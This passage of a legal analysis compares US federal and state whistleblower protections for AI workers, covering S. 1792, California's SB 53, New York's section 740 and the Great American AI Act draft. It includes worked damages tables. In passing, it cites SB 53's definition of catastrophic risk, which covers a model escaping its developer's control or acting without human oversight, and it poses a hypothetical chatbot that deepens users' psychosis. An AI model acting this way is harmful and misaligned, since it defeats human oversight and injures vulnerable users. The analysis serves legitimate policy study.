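The first warning about a danger is harder to protect. Suppose the evaluator discovers that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks, tells her supervisor and is fired an hour later. The company could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure, because it had not yet had a chance to respond. She could answer that the company had already failed by building the model without adequate safeguards. That argument might succeed, but a worker deciding whether to speak up could not rely on it. The bill protects a report of a security lapse whether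 or not the company has responded.

Employers have a reasonable argument for applying the condition to reports made outside the company. AI laboratories look for dangerous capabilities so that they can fix them, and without the condition an employee could take every routine finding to a government agency while colleagues were still working on it. Congress could keep the condition for those reports and drop it for internal warnings, where this argument doesn't apply.

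### What would the evaluator's claim be worth?

Suppose the evaluator earned $300,000 a year in cash and $250,000 a year in vested equity. She is out of the job for 18 months and earns $150,000 elsewhere in that time. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that a court would subtract her other earnings before doubling. The amount depends heavily on how the court treats the equity.

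| Treatment of the lost equity | Calculation | Award before interest and legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable | ($450,000 − $150,000) × 2 | $600,000 |
| Compensatory damages, not doubled | $600,000 + $375,000 | $975,000 |
| Back pay | ($450,000 + $375,000 − $150,000) × 2 | $1,350,000 |

Her actual loss, including equity, is $675,000. If the court excluded equity from back pay, double back pay would be $600,000, or about 89% of her loss. If she instead received $1.5 million a year in equity, the average at OpenAI in 2025, she would lose $2.55 million over the same period, and the $600,000 would cover less than a quarter of it.

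The law on unvested equity is unsettled. A court may not regard it as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages", although that case did not interpret a federal whistleblower statute. Other courts have allowed workers to recover equity as damages, but have called the amounts speculative. The worker must also persuade the court that she would have stayed until the shares vested. If the company is private, its shares have no market price, and staff often depend on the company to arrange sales.

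Vested equity should be easier to recover, because the worker has already earned it. The Grassley bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, and cancelling a former employee's shares in response to a report fits that wording fairly well. Sayidali and colleagues still think the point is uncertain enough to justify adding a sentence that names cancelling equity as a form of retaliation.

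Gitau and colleagues would also include equity in the definition of back pay, so that a worker would recover twice its value. Employers would probably object that this could produce a windfall. If the evaluator's $375,000 in shares doubled in value before judgment, the company might owe $1.5 million for them. Congress could address much of that objection by requiring the company to deliver the shares that would have vested and doubling only the cash part of back pay.

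### The proposed amendments

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues published proposals for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). One of the most useful proposals concerns agreements that discourage reporting. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. But the bill makes such agreements unenforceable only where they conflict with its protections, so a company could keep using them, and an employee who did not know her rights might stay silent.

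In securities law, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede communication with the SEC, so a restrictive agreement can break the rule even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. The AIWI and CARMA version would cover any agreement that a worker could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report.

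Employers might object that this would cover their standard confidentiality contracts. They could usually comply by adding a clear exception for protected reports, which seems a small burden. Enforcement would be harder, because a worker who has signed a bad contract but still has her job has no back pay to recover. A government agency would therefore need the power to act.

The proposed fines could supply that power if Congress extended them to these agreements. As drafted, they punish retaliation, at up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, about 37 times the evaluator's largest award in the table. A large company would take a fine that large seriously, but employers would call it disproportionate to a dispute over one dismissal. A fixed cap, or a fine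 for repeated violations only, would be easier to defend.

The paper also proposes prison terms for people who knowingly retaliate, with a maximum of five years if the worker disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since such dangers are a central subject of the bill, this "aggravated" offence could become the usual one. Managers might then hesitate to discipline anyone who had made a report, even when they had good reason to.

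Workers on visas such as the H-1B can lose the right to stay in the country when they lose their jobs. Reinstatement two years later is of little use to an engineer who has had to leave. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. They would also let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. Their proposal requires a credible showing, with documents, that the employer acted because of the report. This should exclude the weakest claims, though employers and immigration officials might worry that people would file weak complaints to gain time.

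AIR21 already provides preliminary reinstatement once OSHA finds reasonable cause, although the paper describes the bill as offering relief only after a worker wins. This makes the case for injunctions less straightforward than the paper suggests. Preliminary reinstatement could be especially valuable at an AI company, because a worker who is back on the payroll may keep her visa and her vesting schedule. A court injunction would still help, because it could stop a company from cancelling shares and because it is unclear whether courts can enforce OSHA's preliminary orders.

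Reinstatement does not really give a safety evaluator her job back if she regains her title but cannot use the company's unreleased models. The company may have security reasons for limiting her access, or may use security as a pretext, and a judge would find it hard to tell which. If OSHA instead orders the company to pay her to stay at home, someone must decide whether her equity continues to vest.

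Laboratories often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes under an unpaid partnership. A researcher doing this testing is employed by the independent organisation, not the laboratory. If she warned a government agency about the model, the bill would forbid her employer to dismiss her for it, but would not stop the laboratory from cutting off her access. If she took her concern only to the laboratory's safety team, even her protection against her own employer would be doubtful, because the bill covers internal reports to people who work for the whistleblower's own employer.

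Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone given access to a company's non-public system under a written agreement. Companies would say they need to be able to end access when a tester breaks the terms, and that greater legal risk would make them invite fewer testers. The second concern is more serious because much of this testing is voluntary. An amendment could reduce the risk by letting companies end access for a breach they can document.

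### Progress in Congress

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Senators Blackburn and Hawley, and three Democrats, Senators Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the same text that day as H.R. 3460, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracking page, shows the Senate bill still in committee and no committee activity. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

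Grassley and Coons also sought similar protections through the annual defence bill for 2027, S. 4784, to which they submitted amendment SA 6115 on 24 June 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could take it up later. It was one of more than 370 amendments submitted that day, and most amendments to a defence bill never get a vote. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in the Grassley bill. They also say it extends protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. In August they still thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

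The National Whistleblower Center supports the bill, and Senator Grassley's office also lists the National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge and the Secure AI Project as supporters. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold wrote that they had seen no substantial opposition from industry and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure. They also noted that Obernolte had led the effort to stop states from regulating AI, so the bill appeals to at least some opponents of regulation. Much of the detailed criticism comes from people who want a stronger law. Despite the lack of organised opposition, neither bill has made it out of committee.

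## How do state laws and bills enforce the same protection?

The Grassley bill is still in committee, but California and New York already protect some AI workers. Both states let a worker sue in state court without first complaining to an agency. However, California's AI law covers few people and only very large dangers, and New York relies on a general employment law that does not mention AI.

### Who can use California's SB 53?

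Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its whistleblower sections took effect in January 2026. They bind "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, though the list has probably grown since.

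The law protects a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that causes injury or property loss. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to cover anyone working on information security, or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The safety evaluator from the earlier examples would probably qualify, but a product engineer who found the same test result by chance might not, and a contractor would not.

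A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a failure to report a serious incident to the state. She can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

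- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large dangers. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would fall outside the second category, however much damage they caused, because people would be directing them. SB 53 also bans large developers from making false statements about catastrophic risks, but the ban relies on the same definition, so it might not help the employee who reported the danger.

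### The late amendments

An earlier draft of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines of the bill and left only employees in safety roles with the new protection. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, but Newsom vetoed it.

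Some early supporters were disappointed by the narrowing. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that a worker would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely, and that the sponsors had taken the laboratories' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the reasons for the late changes, but he defended the law as a bold step because it covers safety practices that may be legal.

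The critics are right about who lost protection, but they overstate what a worker must prove. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The Public Press describes most reports as protected only after someone has been hurt, but the statute uses past incidents mainly to define which employees are covered. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, not proof that 51 people would die. Still, few people could confidently estimate the casualties from a new kind of accident, and an employee who expects a lawsuit over her estimate may say nothing.

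Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is also weaker than it seems, because SB 53 protects reports to supervisors and government authorities but not to the press or competitors. This limit on recipients addresses the risk of leaks more directly than restricting who may report.

### What can a Californian worker recover?

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains the right to sue. It sets the burden of proof for "a civil action brought pursuant to this section" and lets the court award legal fees to a worker who wins. The burden of proof has the same two steps as AIR21's. These steps clearly apply in court, but it is uncertain whether they would under the Grassley bill.

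SB 53's most useful provision lets a worker ask a court for a temporary injunction. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether a refusal would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order, so a laboratory told to put the evaluator back on the payroll would have to comply at once. By contrast, a company can dispute whether federal courts have the power to enforce OSHA's preliminary orders. The laboratory could still discipline the evaluator for unrelated misconduct.

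SB 53 does not mention reinstatement or back pay. A worker who wants either must rely on older laws, which remain available because SB 53's remedies add to those in other laws. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. It carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and the employee can sue for damages. Under section 98.7, the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay her lost wages.

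The gap matters most to a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. Section 1102.5 does not protect her report, so she has to rely on SB 53, which does not name the damages she can claim. LawAI assumes that she could recover damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects more litigation over the types of relief available. LawAI's view seems more likely, because a court would have little reason to let a worker sue for retaliation and then refuse to compensate her. Still, the legislature could easily have settled the question by naming the damages in the statute.

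Under section 1107.2 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.2*), a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. The Public Press takes this to limit what a whistleblower can recover. A more natural reading is that a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, because the definition of that risk uses almost the same words. SB 53 does not otherwise deal with companies that cancel a whistleblower's shares.

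Luskin also points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements. California could not easily have banned them, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally stops states from exempting employment disputes from arbitration. Congress can create such an exemption, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley.

### The 90-day presumption and the Labor Commissioner

SB 497, a general California law enacted in 2023, makes retaliation easier to prove. It created the 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy. If a company dismisses a worker within 90 days of her report, it has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason. If it does, the worker has to prove her case in the usual way. A later dismissal carries no presumption, although a court could still treat the timing as evidence.

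The presumption may not help a worker who relies only on SB 53. According to LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), SB 497 amended sections 98.6, 1102.5 and 1197.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 added its own sections two years later and did not repeat the presumption. An employee who reports a violation of law therefore has a better claim to the presumption than one who reports a lawful but catastrophic risk.

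Section 98.7 lets a worker complain to the Labor Commissioner within a year instead of going to court. If the Commissioner finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, she can ask a court for a temporary injunction while she investigates. This could help a worker who has just lost her salary and cannot afford a lawyer. But the Commissioner does not have to seek an injunction, so a worker who needs one quickly may prefer to ask the court for it herself.

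The penalties are small for large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI contrasts the $10,000 maximum for retaliation with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. The retaliation penalty is at most 0.002% of such a developer's annual revenue. Damages and an injunction are a more serious threat.

### New York's general law

New York's Labor Law section 740 covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors in every industry. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that the employer's activity breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This test is close to the one in the Grassley bill, but it does not require that the employer has failed to respond appropriately. New York's law also has no equivalent of California's 50-person threshold.

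A worker can report to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless an exception applies, such as imminent and serious danger. She has two years from the retaliation to sue in state court, where either side can have a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate her, or to pay her instead, and to compensate her for lost wages, benefits "and other remuneration", a phrase that gives her a reasonable argument for recovering equity. The court can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000, and award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

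The main weakness of New York's Section 740 is its standard of proof. It does not adopt the contributing-factor test, and it gives employers a defence if they acted on grounds other than the report. The evaluator with two missed deadlines and a written warning would have a harder case in New York than in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The Public Press reports that early drafts had separate whistleblower clauses, but the enacted law leaves the subject to section 740. AI workers probably lost little from the omission. Section 740 already covers more people and more kinds of danger than California's SB 53, and a clause modelled on SB 53 could have encouraged employers to argue that only catastrophic risks count.

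| | California, SB 53 | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | Grassley bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered workers | Frontier developers' employees with responsibility for critical safety risks | All employees | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| Reportable matter | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of law | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Federal violations; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses |
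| First forum | State court | State court or Labor Commissioner | State court | Department of Labor |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same | Ordinary causation | The same as California before the department; uncertain in court |
| Relief | Injunction and legal fees; damages not specified | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement or pay in place of it, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

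### A chatbot that worsens psychosis

Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, considers how the California law and the Grassley bill would apply to a serious but not catastrophic danger, a chatbot that encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. Suppose an analyst at the chatbot's company finds that long conversations are worsening some users' psychosis. She tells her supervisor, and the company fires her 40 days later.

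Under SB 53, she would almost certainly lose. The chatbot has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime autonomously or escaped control. Even if it seriously harmed 1,000 users, they would have fallen ill separately, not in a single incident. She may not be a covered employee either.

Her better claim in California is under section 1102.5, but she must identify a law that the company may have broken. If it advertised the chatbot as safe for people with mental illness when its own data showed otherwise, she could reasonably believe that it had misled consumers. She could then use California's favourable burden of proof and probably the 90-day presumption. If the company had not advertised the chatbot that way, she could argue only that her dismissal violated public policy.

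In New York she could report the danger itself. The company might answer that the danger affects a few vulnerable users, not the public, or that her evidence is too vague to show a "specific" danger. Records of particular users getting worse after particular kinds of conversation would be a strong reply. She could sue immediately, but she would have to prove causation without the contributing-factor test.

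Gantt considers the harm a substantial and specific danger to public health under the Grassley bill. That is probably right, but if the company dismissed her after her first warning, it could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Her case would be much stronger if managers had read her findings, left the chatbot unchanged and dismissed her after a second warning. She would also have to complain to the Labor Department, probably within 90 days.

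The evaluator would recover more under the Grassley bill if she won. Given her cash salary and other earnings in the earlier example, her net loss would be $300,000. A New York claim would compensate her for that amount, and the Grassley bill would double it to $600,000, before any award for equity, interest or punitive damages. A worker with strong evidence might prefer the federal claim, while one who had only just discovered the danger would be safer with the New York claim.

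### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would add a federal claim to these state remedies and replace some of them.

Section 113 of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) offers the same relief as the Grassley bill, including double back pay. It also copies that bill's procedure, so it has the same problems with the 90-day deadline and the burden of proof in court.

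Section 113 differs from the Grassley bill mainly in what a worker can report. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to AI, and leaves out the Grassley bill's clauses on dangers and security lapses. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' statute, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If that wording extends to private companies, the chatbot analyst could report the danger without showing that her employer had failed to respond.

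A company would argue that those paragraphs protect only federal employees, so a private worker cannot make a disclosure "under" them. The worker would answer that section 113 is about companies, and that its reference to those paragraphs would do almost nothing if it excluded company staff. The worker's reading seems better, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. The sponsors could remove the doubt by writing the danger test into section 113.

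### Would preemption reach state whistleblower laws?

Under Section 121 of the draft, federal law would preempt, or override, some state laws. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The section would exempt generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on what happens after a model's release.

New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would survive because they apply to every industry. The Labor Commissioner's powers, the 90-day presumption and lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy would also survive. The chatbot analyst would keep all her state claims except the one under SB 53, which she would probably have lost anyway.

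SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify. It applies only to AI developers, so it is not a law of general applicability. Employers could argue that it regulates development because it governs how companies handle warnings about models in training. Workers could reply that dismissing an employee is not development, which the draft defines as acts such as training, modifying and evaluating a model. The workers' argument fits the definition better. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the clause could preempt the state laws on frontier developers, and a court might treat SB 53 as a single scheme.

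Even if SB 53's whistleblower section survived, employees would have less to report. Much of the law's value comes from requiring companies to publish safety plans and disclose incidents, because employees can report companies that don't. The draft would replace those requirements with similar federal ones, and section 1102.5 already protects employees who report federal violations. The federal requirements would expire after three years along with the preemption clause, unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date, so workers would keep their federal remedy but might have fewer AI rules whose violation they could report.

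### One national rule or state lawsuits?

Supporters of federal preemption want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters calls it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). This argument is strong for technical standards, since a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, but much weaker for retaliation. A company can obey every state's whistleblower law by not punishing people who report dangers, and the extra cost of notices and reporting channels is modest.

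A federal claim would also protect workers in states with weak laws, and it could keep their cases out of arbitration. But Congress can provide these benefits without removing any state remedy. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly preserves workers' rights under state law, so an employee can use whichever law suits her case. State remedies are worth keeping because they let workers go straight to court and, in New York, protect a first warning. Employers may face two claims over one dismissal, but courts can prevent a worker from recovering the same lost wages twice.

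Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July 2026 the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, which appears to omit the whistleblower section. The sponsors' announcement lists audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks but no protection against retaliation. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls section 113 the draft's "best-thought-out provision" and criticises the new bill on whistleblower protection.

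The new preemption clause covers transparency, audits and incident reporting. It again exempts general laws but has no three-year limit. According to the commentary's account of the sponsors' summary, it would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Retaliation is not one of the three subjects, so SB 53's whistleblower section has a better chance of surviving than under the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Grassley bill.
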